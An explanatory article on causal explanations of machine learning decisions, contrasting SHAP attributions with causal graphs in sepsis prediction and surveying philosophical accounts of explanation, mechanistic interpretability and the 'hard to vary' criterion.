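# Causal explanations of machine learning decisions that use expert knowledge

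## What is a causal explanation of a model's decision?

A causal explanation of a machine learning decision explains a model's output in terms of causes and effects. It is part of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), a field that develops methods for showing people how a model arrives at its results. Most XAI methods use only the model and its data, but causal methods also use what a doctor, engineer or scientist knows about causes and effects in their field. Many of the examples come from medicine, where misunderstanding a cause can lead to the wrong treatment.

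Sepsis, the body's dysregulated response to infection, is a typical case. Doctors need to catch it early, and some hospitals help them with a predictive model, a program that has learned from past patients' records to turn measurements such as temperature and blood pressure into a risk score. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes one called COMPOSER, which ran in two emergency departments in San Diego. It estimates the risk that sepsis will begin within the next four hours. When the score passes a threshold, the nurse who opens the patient's chart sees an alert with the top reasons for the score.

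Suppose the top reason is low blood pressure. *Causality in Explainable AI*, an article from CHAI, a British research hub on causality in healthcare AI, says a clinician will naturally infer that sepsis caused this patient's pressure to drop. That explanation is medically sound and may be true of this patient, but the tool has supplied no evidence for it. The alert shows only that the low reading raised the model's score. The patient may not have sepsis, since only about 20% of alerts were correct at the threshold the San Diego team chose. Blood pressure also falls for other reasons. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later system, built around COMPOSER, that checks uncertain cases against 19 conditions, including gastrointestinal bleeding, cardiogenic shock and anaphylaxis.

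### What a feature attribution reports

Lists of reasons like these usually come from feature attribution, which divides a model's output among its inputs (its "features"). The best-known method, SHAP, takes the difference between the patient's score and the model's average score over a reference group, and divides it among the inputs. The average and the inputs' contributions add up exactly to the patient's score, as *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) explains. SHAP calculates each input's share using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory.

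For example, if the average score is 10% and this patient's score is 40%, SHAP might attribute 20 of the 30 extra percentage points to blood pressure and the other 10 to temperature and heart rate. It calculates these figures by altering the model's inputs and recording the outputs. No patient's blood pressure changes, and the result is the same whether sepsis, bleeding or a badly fitted cuff caused the low reading.

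Published research often claims more than attribution methods show. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) collects examples from applied papers, such as the claim that one feature is more important than another "for the underlying phenomenon", and points out that no standard attribution method supports them without strong extra assumptions. In a single sentence, *BOBM*, a paper on a sepsis model, rightly describes SHAP values as statistical associations and then says that clinicians draw "direct causal effects" from them. The feature ranking in *Early prediction of sepsis in the ICU* shows why this is risky. Arterial pressure ranks near the top, but so do mechanical ventilation and vasoactive drugs, which support blood pressure. These treatments presumably predict sepsis because doctors give them to patients who are already very ill.

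SHAP values don't reliably show how even the model's own prediction would change if an input changed. Günther and colleagues imagine a doctor who sees a plot in which the SHAP value for age rises with age, and concludes that the model would rate this patient as higher-risk if the patient were older. In one of their examples, raising the patient's age while keeping every other input fixed lowers the prediction. This happens because a change in age can also change the SHAP values of the other inputs, which the plot for age doesn't show. The doctor's conclusion is safe only if the model is additive, meaning that its output is a sum of separate terms, one for each input.

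### Causal graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

A claim about sepsis itself requires a model of sepsis. The simplest kind is a causal graph, a diagram of variables in which an arrow from A to B means that changing A would change B. The graph for the patient above needs only four variables, with arrows from sepsis to blood pressure, from bleeding to blood pressure, and from blood pressure to the score. The first two arrows come from medical knowledge, and the third comes from how the software works.

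A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable. In the definition that Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use, the equation computes a variable from its direct causes in the graph and a noise term, which stands for chance, and the noise terms are independent of one another. For the example, still with invented numbers:

- pressure = 85 − 25 × sepsis − 25 × bleeding + chance
- score = 100 − pressure

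Sepsis and bleeding equal 1 when present and 0 when absent. Each occurs in one patient in ten, independently of the other. Pressure is measured in millimetres of mercury and typically varies randomly by about 10 in either direction. The score is a percentage, and its equation holds when temperature and heart rate are fixed at this patient's values. Average pressure is 80, so a reading of 60 accounts for the 20 points that SHAP attributed to pressure.

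An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x from outside. This means replacing the equation for X with a constant and erasing the arrows that lead into X in the graph. Suppose a doctor gives a drug that brings the pressure up to 85, which is do(pressure = 85). The score drops from 40% to 15%. The intervention doesn't change whether the patient has sepsis, because no arrow runs from pressure to sepsis.

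The probability of sepsis therefore depends on whether a patient's pressure is observed or set. In this example, about 42% of patients whose pressure happens to be 60 have sepsis, compared with 10% of all patients. If someone forced the pressure of randomly chosen patients down to 60, 10% of them would still have sepsis. In symbols, P(sepsis | pressure = 60) is about 42%, and P(sepsis | do(pressure = 60)) is 10%. A risk model learns the first kind of probability, which is based on observed values.

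A counterfactual describes what would have happened to a particular patient if something had been different. Calculating it means working out the chance term from what is known about the patient, changing the variable in question, and running the equations again. Suppose two patients both have a pressure of 60 and a score of 40%, but one has sepsis and no bleeding, while the other has bleeding and no sepsis. The chance term is zero for both. Without sepsis, the first patient's pressure would have been 85, while the second patient's would still have been 60, because that patient had no sepsis to remove. So "sepsis lowered the pressure" is true only of the first patient, even though both have identical SHAP values.

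In XAI, a "counterfactual explanation" is usually the smallest change to an input that would change the model's prediction. Carloni, Berti and Colantonio (2023) stress in *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* that this is quite distinct from a counterfactual in the causal sense. For example, "With a recorded pressure of 80, the score would have been 20%" describes the software, but not what would have had to happen to the patient for the pressure to be 80.

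### Three questions

The doctor who sees the alert may be asking about the model, the patient, or treatment. People often confuse these questions, which require different evidence.

| Question | In the sepsis case | What the answer rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the model give this output? | Why is the score 40%? | Tests on the model |
| Why is this happening in the world? | Why is the pressure low? | Causal knowledge of the illness, and findings about this patient |
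| What should the user do? | Antibiotics, a transfusion, or neither? | The effect of each action, and a judgement of its benefits and harms |

Anyone with access to the software can investigate why the score is 40% by changing the inputs and watching the output. This is a causal inquiry about the program, and it requires no theory of sepsis. An expert still helps by noticing when an altered input describes an impossible patient, or by explaining the result in clinical terms.

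Testing the software cannot show why a patient's blood pressure is low, because the cause is in the patient's body. Choosing a treatment also requires causal knowledge, but not always knowledge of the mechanism. A randomised trial can show that a drug saves lives without showing how, and a doctor can act on that result. *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* makes a related distinction between understanding how a phenomenon comes about and having enough justification to do or not do something. Physicians mostly need the second in their daily work.

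Prediction alone gives little guidance about how to act. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) describes an algorithm that predicts which heart failure patients will die within five years. A previous hospital stay may be a useful predictor, but nobody would propose to reduce deaths by keeping patients out of hospital.

In *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) simulated 20,000 hospital patients, choosing the causes of kidney disease so that they knew the correct explanation. They trained a model to predict the disease and used SHAP to rank its predictors. The model predicted well, but its strongest predictor was an insulin prescription, which had no effect on kidney disease in the simulation. Diabetes caused both the prescription and the kidney disease, and the model had no data on diabetes. A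 doctor who took the ranking as advice would stop the insulin and harm the patient. The model also lowered the predicted risk for older patients, although age raised the risk in the simulation. This reversal occurred because the data included only people in hospital. Age and kidney disease each made admission more likely, so among those admitted, younger patients had kidney disease more often. The pattern was real in that group and useful for predicting the disease within it.

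### Why data seldom supply the causes

More data of the same kind would not have fixed the ranking. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts causal questions into three levels, called seeing (observation), doing (intervention) and imagining (counterfactuals). Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Supervised learning, which is used to produce risk scores, belongs to the level of seeing, and *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) also places it there. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarises the theorem behind this ordering, which states that for almost all structural causal models, observational data do not fully determine the answers to questions about interventions and counterfactuals.

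In the sepsis example, a hospital that records only sepsis and blood pressure will find that they are associated. A graph with an arrow from sepsis to blood pressure fits that finding, and so does one with the arrow reversed. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) notes that algorithms that infer causal graphs from observations can only narrow the candidates to a class of graphs that fit the data equally well. Sometimes that class is small. If the hospital also recorded bleeding, the data could in principle reveal the arrows from sepsis and bleeding to blood pressure, provided that no hidden common cause interferes.

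Pearl gives a case where the data offer no check whatever. Someone wants the effect of a treatment X on an outcome Y, and a third variable Z, say the severity of the illness, influences both. If the graph is right, the effect follows from a simple formula:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(Y | X, z) P(z)

The estimate compares treated and untreated patients of equal severity, then averages the results, weighting each comparison by how common that severity is. But this graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, so it is compatible with any data, and the estimate depends on whether the person who drew the graph was right.

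Hernán and colleagues conclude that prediction and causal inference differ mainly in the role of expert knowledge. Both need an expert to pose the question, but only causal inference needs causal expertise to answer it. A hospital can measure how accurate its risk score is by waiting to see who falls ill, whereas no metric computed from observational data measures the accuracy of a causal estimate. They allow two exceptions. Researchers can estimate average effects from randomised experiments without detailed causal knowledge, and in systems with fully known rules, such as the game of Go, an algorithm can work out the consequences of every move. The rules governing sepsis are not fully known, and experts' knowledge is fallible and incomplete. Carriero and colleagues observe that a full causal graph is rarely available for clinical models with many variables.

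### Faithfulness, plausibility and causability

Researchers commonly judge explanations by their faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does, and plausibility is how believable it seems to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separated the two and warned that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because it leads people to trust the model without good reason.

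An explanation can also be faithful but implausible, and such explanations are often valuable. CHAI describes a model that correctly classified a brain scan as cancerous. ReX, a tool that looks for the parts of an image that suffice to produce the model's classification, highlighted the patient's eyeball instead of the tumour. No doctor would accept that reason, and it exposed a fault in the model. But an implausible reason does not always indicate a fault. Carriero and colleagues' reversed effect of age would seem absurd to a kidney specialist, but it described the hospital's patients correctly.

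Researchers can easily test plausibility by asking people, but faithfulness is harder to test because they cannot read a complex model's reasoning directly and have to rely on indirect measures. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that these measures can disagree across tasks and models.

Neither standard covers what the reader of an explanation comes to understand. Holzinger, Langs and colleagues (2019), in *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine*, introduced the word "causability" for this, modelled on "usability". It is the extent to which an explanation gives a human expert a specified level of causal understanding, effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily, in a given setting. They treat explainability as a property of a system, which can highlight the parts of its workings that contributed to a result,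 and causability as a property of a person. For example, two doctors may read the same sepsis alert from a system that is equally explainable to both, yet one thinks of bleeding and orders a test while the other wrongly blames an infection. Holzinger and colleagues add that a machine's explanation can be assessed this way only if the machine uses a causal model, which most do not, or if someone defines a mapping between its model and the human one.

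Causability is hard to measure. *Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (Holzinger, Carrington and Müller, 2019) proposed a questionnaire of ten statements, each rated from 1 to 5, with the total divided by 50. As an illustration, one doctor rated the Framingham tool, which predicts heart disease from seven facts such as age, smoking and cholesterol. It scored 0.86, with full marks for helping the doctor to understand causality. But the doctor presumably already knew that smoking damages the heart, so that understanding may not have come from the tool. Such a questionnaire measures whether people feel they understand, and a persuasive but false explanation could score well.

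### Ways of combining the expert and the model

Researchers have tried several ways to supply the missing mapping. One is to use the expert's graph when calculating feature scores, so that each input's credit depends on the causal relations between variables, as in Martin and Haufe's method. Another is to use the graph to generate counterfactuals. If a drug that raises blood pressure also changes heart rate, a realistic counterfactual has to change both. A third approach leaves the graph out of the calculation and uses the expert's concepts to describe the model's behaviour. For example, a doctor might propose that the model's score responds to dehydration, which is not among the inputs, and then test whether the score rises and falls as that hypothesis predicts.

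Carloni and colleagues, who reviewed 51 publications on causality and XAI, also found work in the opposite direction, which uses explanations of models to suggest causal hypotheses for scientists to test. They prefer to treat causality as the basis for explanation. Karimi (2026) makes a stronger claim in the title of *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*. How much a causal graph adds to an explanation depends partly on what an explanation has to contain, which philosophers of science disagreed about long before machine learning.

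## What do the sciences mean by an explanation?

Since the 1940s, philosophers of science have disagreed about what an explanation is, but most accept that it has the same few parts. The explanandum is what needs explaining, the explanans is what someone offers to explain it, and an explanatory relation connects the two. Durán (2021), in *Dissecting scientific explanation in AI (sXAI)*, applies these parts to medical AI without choosing between the rival theories. Durán also considers who receives the explanation and in what setting.

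A network that reads mammograms, which Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, use as their example, shows how this works. Researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital built it to rate the density of breast tissue, an independent risk factor for breast cancer. They trained it on 41,479 mammograms to sort images into four categories: fatty, scattered, heterogeneous and dense. On 8,977 test images it agreed with experts 77% of the time, and later, in the clinic, 90% of the time. Suppose it labels one patient's mammogram "dense". Durán's parts might then look like this:

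- Explanandum: the network labelled this image "dense" rather than "heterogeneous".
- Explanans: white tissue covers most of the image.
- Explanatory relation: with less white tissue in the image, the label would have been different.
- Receiver: a radiologist who is deciding whether the patient needs another scan.

An engineer looking for a bug would need a different explanans, perhaps a faulty layer of the network. The white area can't explain why the patient's tissue is dense, because the density caused the white area.

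The alternative named after "rather than" also matters, since a good reason for "dense" rather than "fatty" may not be a reason for "dense" rather than "heterogeneous". *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) summarises the work of the philosopher McDonnell, who considers such a contrast necessary.

Durán objects to the long-standing habit of treating classifications as explanations. Telling the radiologist that the image belongs with the dense ones only repeats what needs explaining. *Explainable Medical AI* (2025) distinguishes how-explanations from why-explanations, and finds that the technical literature has concentrated on the "how", with less on why an algorithm classifies, say, a mole as malignant.

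### Laws, probabilities and causes

The main theories differ over how an explanation must relate to what it explains. In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that to explain an event is to deduce it from true premises, including at least one law of nature that the deduction needs. For example, a steel ball rolls across a table because magnets attract ferrous metals and someone has brought a magnet close. Erasmus and colleagues explain the mammogram's label in the same way, using premises from which it can be calculated. These are the network's architecture, all its weights (the numbers that training adjusts, about 11 million in a network of this type), the pixel values, and the rule that an image goes to the most probable class.

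A valid deduction can still fail to explain. Anyone can deduce the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Similarly, all salt under a magic spell dissolves in water, but the spell doesn't make it dissolve.

Wesley Salmon's statistical relevance model (1970) deals with the spell. A factor C is relevant to an outcome E in a population A if it changes the probability of E:

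P(E | A and C) ≠ P(E | A)

Enchanted salt dissolves as often as ordinary salt, so the spell is irrelevant to why it dissolves. A factor can help to explain an outcome without making it highly probable, although Hempel had required a high probability in statistical explanations. For example, a factor that raises the risk of a disease from 1% to 5% can help to explain a case of it. For the mammogram, the white area is relevant if images with more white tissue get the label "dense" more often.

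But a factor can be relevant to an outcome without causing it, as the insulin prescription was to kidney disease in Carriero and colleagues' simulation. By 1984 Salmon had turned to a causal-mechanical account, in which explaining an event means showing how it fits into the causal structure of the world, which consists of causal processes and their interactions. A causal process can carry a mark continuously through space and time, which a moving particle can do but a moving shadow cannot. The X-ray beam in a mammogram is a clear example. Dense tissue absorbs more of the beam, and the beam carries that difference to the detector, which explains why dense tissue looks white in the image. Erasmus and colleagues also treat the operations of a network's layers as causal processes and the signals between nodes as interactions, which is much more disputable.

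In James Woodward's interventionist account (2003), X causes Y if an intervention on X that leaves alone everything else that could affect Y would change Y. The account doesn't require a physical process. An explanation has to answer "what if things had been different?" questions. This solves the flagpole problem, since a taller pole would cast a longer shadow, but lengthening the shadow with a lamp would not make the pole taller. To explain the label, someone could darken the white areas of the mammogram step by step, keep the rest of the image fixed, and record when "dense" changes to "heterogeneous". *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza) discusses the philosopher Stefan Buijsman's view that one altered image is not enough and that an explanation needs a generalisation that also covers other images.

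### Explaining by mechanism

Darkening the image shows that the white area makes a difference to the label, but not how it does so. The "new mechanists" want an explanation to show how. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver (2000) described a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly lead from starting conditions to final ones. In protein synthesis, the entities include ribosomes and messenger RNA, and the activities include binding and moving along the strand. The process starts when the RNA binds to a ribosome and ends when the finished protein comes free.

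Biologists find mechanisms in several steps, which they usually repeat many times:

1. They describe the phenomenon.
2. They decompose it. Functional decomposition divides the task into smaller tasks, and structural decomposition divides the system into physical parts. The two divisions may not match at first.
3. They localise each function by finding the part that performs it, and test whether it really does.
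4. They work out the organisation, meaning how the parts are connected and how each stage affects the next.
5. Sometimes they recompose the mechanism as a working model, to see whether the parts they have found are enough.

The decomposition stops at parts that the discipline treats as unproblematic. For the mammogram network, Erasmus and colleagues stop at nodes and layers and ignore the computer's circuits, unless there is some sign that the circuits affect the label.

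*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) argues that researchers should study complex networks the way biologists study organisms. Programmers choose the number and type of layers, but training determines what the parts do. The paper uses the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A heatmap could show that the label mattered, but not why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who examined CLIP's neurons found some that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the error predictable.

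Their main case is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. The researchers generated the image that most activated each neuron in the first five convolutional layers, and sorted the neurons into families, such as detectors of lines or of colour contrast. They then traced the connections of the curve detectors back to the input. Simple edge filters feed into detectors of short lines, which combine into detectors of longer lines and slight curves, and then of full curves. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters.

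A rival hypothesis was that these neurons respond only to a few particular curved objects. The team tested this with artificial curves and found that the neurons responded whatever the colour or fill. One researcher then set the weights of a curve-detecting network by hand, following the same design, and it responded to the same images much as the original did. This is strong evidence that the account of the circuit is right, because a wrong one would probably have produced a network that behaved differently.

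Rabiza discusses the same case and adds one from Anthropic, whose researchers studied a small language model. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers looked for patterns across neurons. They decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 "features", including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human rater who didn't know which items were features and which were neurons found the features much easier to interpret.

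Kästner and Crook answer several objections to this programme. One is that a model such as GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, is too complex. They reply that researchers look for recurring patterns and need not inspect every parameter. Another is that biologists still don't understand the brain. They reply that a network's weights, by contrast, are all available, and that researchers can run any experiment on it with complete precision. A third is that functions are spread across the whole network. They reply that the relevant parts need not be neurons or layers, and that how far a given network can be decomposed is an empirical question.

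These are good reasons to try, but Kästner and Crook promise an explanation of how a system works as a whole, and the curve circuit covers only one small task in the early layers. Their paper has no comparable explanation of a medical decision. Explaining the mammogram network's decisions this way would require finding the units that respond to white tissue and showing how later layers turn their output into a label.

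Some mechanists would deny that a neural network is a mechanism, because it is a mathematical description that many different computers can run. Rabiza answers that it can serve as a "mechanism sketch", which deliberately leaves out the hardware, but concedes that the parts researchers find may not match any concept a doctor has. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, include the causal-mechanistic requirement in their definition of mechanistic interpretability and also require its explanations to be falsifiable.

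### Can these accounts explain a neural network?

Erasmus and colleagues argue that complexity does not make a model less explainable, contrary to what many people in machine learning assume. They argue that Hempel's accounts, Salmon's causal processes and the new mechanism all apply to networks, however complex. If a label follows from a law and some facts, it also follows from those facts and ten more detailed laws that together imply the first. The argument is longer but is still a deduction from laws, just as a mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism.

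In their view, complexity reduces understanding, which depends partly on the person. An engineer may follow an explanation that a radiologist can't. They use "interpretation" for turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand, for example by replacing a variable *v* with "radiologically white tissue". They accept the implication that a printout of 11 million weights, with the pixel values and the arithmetic, counts as an explanation even if nobody learns anything from it.

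They hold the same view of Philip Kitcher's account, in which science explains by deriving many phenomena from a few patterns of argument. Yunus Prasetya objected that a long description of one network adds many premises and may explain only that network. Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, replied that such an explanation may be unimpressive but is still an explanation.

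In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez considers their main claim either trivial or false. The claim is trivial if "explanation" means whatever produced the output, whether or not anyone knows what that was. Páez thinks the claim is false if "explanation" means a true description that someone can actually give.

Páez's best argument concerns laws. Hempel required laws to be general and excluded any statement that amounts to a finite list of particular facts. The weights of one trained network look like such a list, which is a serious problem for explanation by deduction from laws. But Páez weakens this argument by also comparing a trained model, which has infinitely many possible inputs, to a law of nature.

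The argument from verification is less convincing. Páez points out that many different settings of the weights can be equally accurate, and concludes that nobody can check which one produced the output. The training data may not determine a single setting, but the developer has the file containing the weights, as Kästner and Crook's reply about the brain assumes. Páez's point applies better to a hospital that buys closed software and never sees the file.

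Páez also denies that there are real causes inside a network. Numbers pass from node to node, and calling them signals is only an analogy. Páez sees no way to match the computer's physical processes to the network's mathematical operations. This counts against Salmon's account, and against the new mechanism unless Rabiza's sketches are acceptable. It doesn't affect Woodward's account, which needs only interventions and their results. Páez finds Woodward's account a more natural choice. Erasmus and colleagues set Woodward's account aside because he wants explanations to be "deeper or more satisfying", which they regard as a test of how good an explanation is rather than of whether something is an explanation.

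Both sides therefore agree that people often fail to understand complex networks, but they disagree about whether an explanation that nobody can use counts as an explanation. Páez prefers to talk about understanding, and to judge it by whether people can use it successfully. A student who has memorised that carbon dioxide causes global warming doesn't understand it without also being able to say what would happen if things changed. Someone who understands a machine might also be able to repair it or even trick it.

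Páez argues that a simplified model of the network can provide this understanding even though it is not strictly true. He quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who points out that a completely faithful explanation would be the original model. That is sensible, but it doesn't remove the need for truth. A radiologist might predict that a darker image would get a different label, and can only check this prediction against what the network does.

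### Explanation as part of research

According to Boge and Mosig (2025) in *Put it to the Test*, a heatmap or a set of Shapley values can help scientists produce an explanation if they combine it with what they know about the subject, form a hypothesis, and test that hypothesis on new evidence. Boge and Mosig don't regard such an output as an explanation in itself.

The history of scurvy shows why explanations matter. James Lind showed in the 18th century that lemons cured the disease, and the British navy began to issue them daily in 1797. The cure then failed repeatedly for more than a century. Boiling the juice or storing it in copper tubes made it much less effective, and so did replacing Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. Nobody could explain the failures until scientists identified vitamin C in the 1930s. That discovery also led to a cheap synthetic version.

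Their first case from AI is a study by Schuhmacher and colleagues (2022), who trained a network to recognise tumours in images of tissue. A heatmap suggested that the network had learned to find cancerous cells, but it might have been responding to bright pixels instead. The heatmap could not settle this, so the researchers stained the tissue with dyes that pathologists use to identify tumours. The result was consistent with the network having learned to find cancerous cells.

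Boge and Mosig describe such contests with a measure of how well a hypothesis H explains new evidence E, where ¬E means that E does not occur. Leaving out the symbol for background evidence, it is:

power = [P(H | E) − P(H | ¬E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | ¬E)]

The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that H is irrelevant to E. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the tumour hypothesis would be 90% probable if the stain matched the heatmap and 10% probable if it didn't. The hypothesis then scores (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. If the only alternative is that the model detects bright pixels, that hypothesis scores −0.8, because it would have explained a mismatch. An experiment is useful when the rival hypotheses' scores differ this much. The problem of rigidity is how to build hypotheses that can score lower than their rivals in such an experiment.

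Boge and Mosig acknowledge the limits of their examples. The stained tissue helped to explain the network, not cancer. In another case, a network identified tumours with microsatellite instability, a consequence of faulty DNA repair that helps doctors to predict whether immune therapy will work. One heatmap highlighted mucus-rich regions, which fits the known mechanism. But the researchers needed that mechanism to interpret the heatmap, so the agreement did not independently test the mechanism.

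A supporter of Erasmus and colleagues could object that testing only gives people a reason to believe an explanation. A lack of vitamin C caused scurvy long before anyone tested the idea. Boge and Mosig can largely accept this, since they mainly ask what makes an explanation credible. A pathologist with one heatmap and two hypotheses still needs the stain to find out which hypothesis is true.

### Can readers tell the kinds apart?

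All these distinctions would be easier to use if readers recognised them. Magnifico and Barbu (2025), in *Emerging categories in scientific explanations*, tested this while building a dataset called SciExpl. They collected 340 explanatory sentences from papers in biotechnology and biophysics, and derived six categories from them:

- causation, where one thing leads to another without intermediate steps
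- mechanistic causation, which includes the steps
- contrastive, which explains why something happened in one case but not in another
- correlation, where two things vary together without any claim about cause
- functional, which explains a trait by what it does
- pragmatic, which explains a choice by its convenience or effectiveness

They then recruited 120 annotators through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and had twelve of them classify each sentence. After removing outliers, they kept ten ratings per sentence and the best 272 sentences.

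The annotators disagreed markedly over whether a sentence expressed plain or mechanistic causation. They also confused correlation, functional and pragmatic explanations with one another. Magnifico and Barbu therefore merged the six categories into three: strong relations (both kinds of causation), weak relations (the three that annotators had confused) and contrastive explanations. Agreement then rose to 0.667 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Magnifico and Barbu call this good, but by Krippendorff's rule of thumb it is about the lowest value that supports even tentative conclusions.

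The dataset also doesn't indicate whether the explanations are true. Magnifico and Barbu's example of a suitable sentence attributes the sky's blue color to refraction in the atmosphere, but the real cause is scattering.

The study suggests that a fixed vocabulary would not work well as labels for users, though it doesn't show that the philosophers' distinctions are unsound. It is reasonable to ask whether a sentence includes intermediate steps, but the answer depends on how much detail the reader expects. A biologist may see a gap where a layperson sees a complete explanation. The merged categories were more reliable, but they erased the difference between saying that a cause has an effect and saying how. A developer who wants a radiologist to notice that difference can't rely on the word "mechanistic" and would have to show the steps.

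## What makes an explanatory hypothesis rigid?

A hypothesis is rigid if nobody can alter it much without losing its power to explain. Suppose a hospital's model flags a patient as likely to get worse, and its inputs are the results of blood tests and the times at which staff took them. Two doctors offer explanations:

- Illness hypothesis: the model senses how ill the patient is.
- Interval hypothesis: the model reads a short interval between blood tests as a sign of a doctor's concern, and ignores the test values.

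An analyst can test both hypotheses by replacing the flagged patient's test times with those of randomly chosen patients, and then doing the same with the test values. The interval hypothesis predicts that shuffling the times lowers the score and shuffling the values doesn't. Any other result counts against it. The illness hypothesis fits every result. Its supporter can say that illness shows up in frequent testing if shuffling the times lowers the score, or in the test values if shuffling those lowers it.

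The interval hypothesis also has a loose part, the phrase "as a sign of a doctor's concern". Intensive care units test everyone often, so replacing it with "as a sign of intensive care" would lead to the same predictions. The doctor needs a further prediction to justify the original phrase. For example, if the record marks which tests were routine, relabelling this patient's urgent tests as routine should lower the score.

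The usual term for this property is "hard to vary". The word "rigidity" has no established definition in work on explanations for experts.

### From falsifiability to "hard to vary"

The idea comes from Karl Popper, who argued in the 1930s that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. Popper criticised the theories of Marx, Freud and Adler for failing this test. He also saw that people can protect a theory from results that contradict it by adding a special assumption or blaming the instruments.

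Falsifiability alone is too weak a standard for explanations, because myths about gods and ghosts can make testable predictions too, as Elton (2020) points out in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*. The physicist David Deutsch proposed a stricter standard, that good explanations are hard to vary, in his talk *A new way to explain explanation* (2009) and his book *The Beginning of Infinity*.

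His main example is the seasons. In a Greek myth, the goddess Demeter is sad whenever her daughter is away in the underworld, and her sadness makes the world cold. The myth is falsifiable because it implies that winter comes everywhere at once, which is false, since Australia has summer during the Greek winter. But a believer could replace Demeter with another goddess and keep every prediction, or account for Australia by deciding that her sadness drives the warmth south. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so sunlight falls steeply on one hemisphere and at a slant on the other. Little in this geometry can be adjusted, and it implies that the two hemispheres must have opposite seasons.

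Elton separates two kinds of variability. Internal variability is how far someone can change an explanation while keeping its predictions, as with the swapped goddess. External variability is how much an explanation has to change to fit new data. Elton adds that any comparison needs a limit on which changes count, because enough additions and deletions can turn any explanation into any other. For the flagged patient, the permitted changes might be naming a different input, reversing the direction of an effect, or adding an exception.

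Deutsch regards his standard as an addition to Popper's philosophy. In an interview on the website nav.al, he said that Popper didn't concentrate enough on explanation, and that testability matters in physics because it is the way to test explanations.

### A formula for rigidity

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) formalized Deutsch's idea mathematically. They were responding to a problem in mechanistic interpretability, where two teams had produced incompatible explanations of the same model and researchers had no agreed way to choose between them. Their Explanatory Virtues Framework collects properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, drawing on Bayesian statistics, Thomas Kuhn's criteria for choosing theories, Deutsch's work and Hempel's view that explanations use laws. They consider simplicity, success at predicting new data, and being hard to vary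 the most important of these properties.

For the last of these, they give an explanation E the score

hv(E) = log(Acc(E)) − k(E)

Acc(E), the accuracy, is the probability that E gives to the observed data, which is different from the share of predictions that turn out right. The term k(E) measures E's complexity. E counts as hard to vary if its score is a local maximum, which means that no small edit raises it. Here is the interval hypothesis with invented numbers and natural logarithms:

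| Version | Accuracy | Complexity | hv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval hypothesis | 0.90 | 0.2 | −0.31 |
| With an exception for weekends | 0.92 | 0.3 | −0.38 |
| Without the clause about test values | 0.70 | 0.1 | −0.46 |

Adding the exception improves the fit slightly, but not enough to justify the extra complexity. Dropping the clause simplifies the hypothesis but loses the prediction that shuffling the values will have no effect. If these are the only permitted edits, the original version is a local maximum.

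The formula also penalises vagueness. Each of the two shuffles either lowers the score or doesn't, so the experiment has four possible outcomes. The illness hypothesis gives no reason to expect one outcome more than another. If it assigns each a probability of 0.25, its hv is −1.39 even with a complexity of zero.

More evidence can justify an exception. If the accuracies in the table applied separately to each of several unrelated patients, their logarithms would add up across patients, but the complexity penalty would count only once. After five patients, the weekend exception would have gained about 0.11, more than its penalty of 0.1, so the version with the exception would score higher. This seems right, because an exception that keeps improving the predictions probably reflects something real.

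Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge the complete record of a network's calculations for one input to be perfectly accurate but easy to vary, because a small change to a single weight usually makes no difference to performance. By their standard, the printout of weights that Erasmus and colleagues accept as an explanation would be a poor one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also have doubts about sparse autoencoders, which split a layer of neurons into thousands of features, because researchers can keep adding features without a clear justification and some features barely affect the model's output.

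### Problems with the formula

Replacing Demeter with another goddess changes neither the myth's accuracy nor its complexity, so its score stays the same. The myth could satisfy the definition if a local maximum can have the same score as its neighbours. The definition must therefore require every permitted edit to lower the score. Reporting how much each edit lowers it would also help, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi's scoring guide favours methods that check whether small changes do serious damage.

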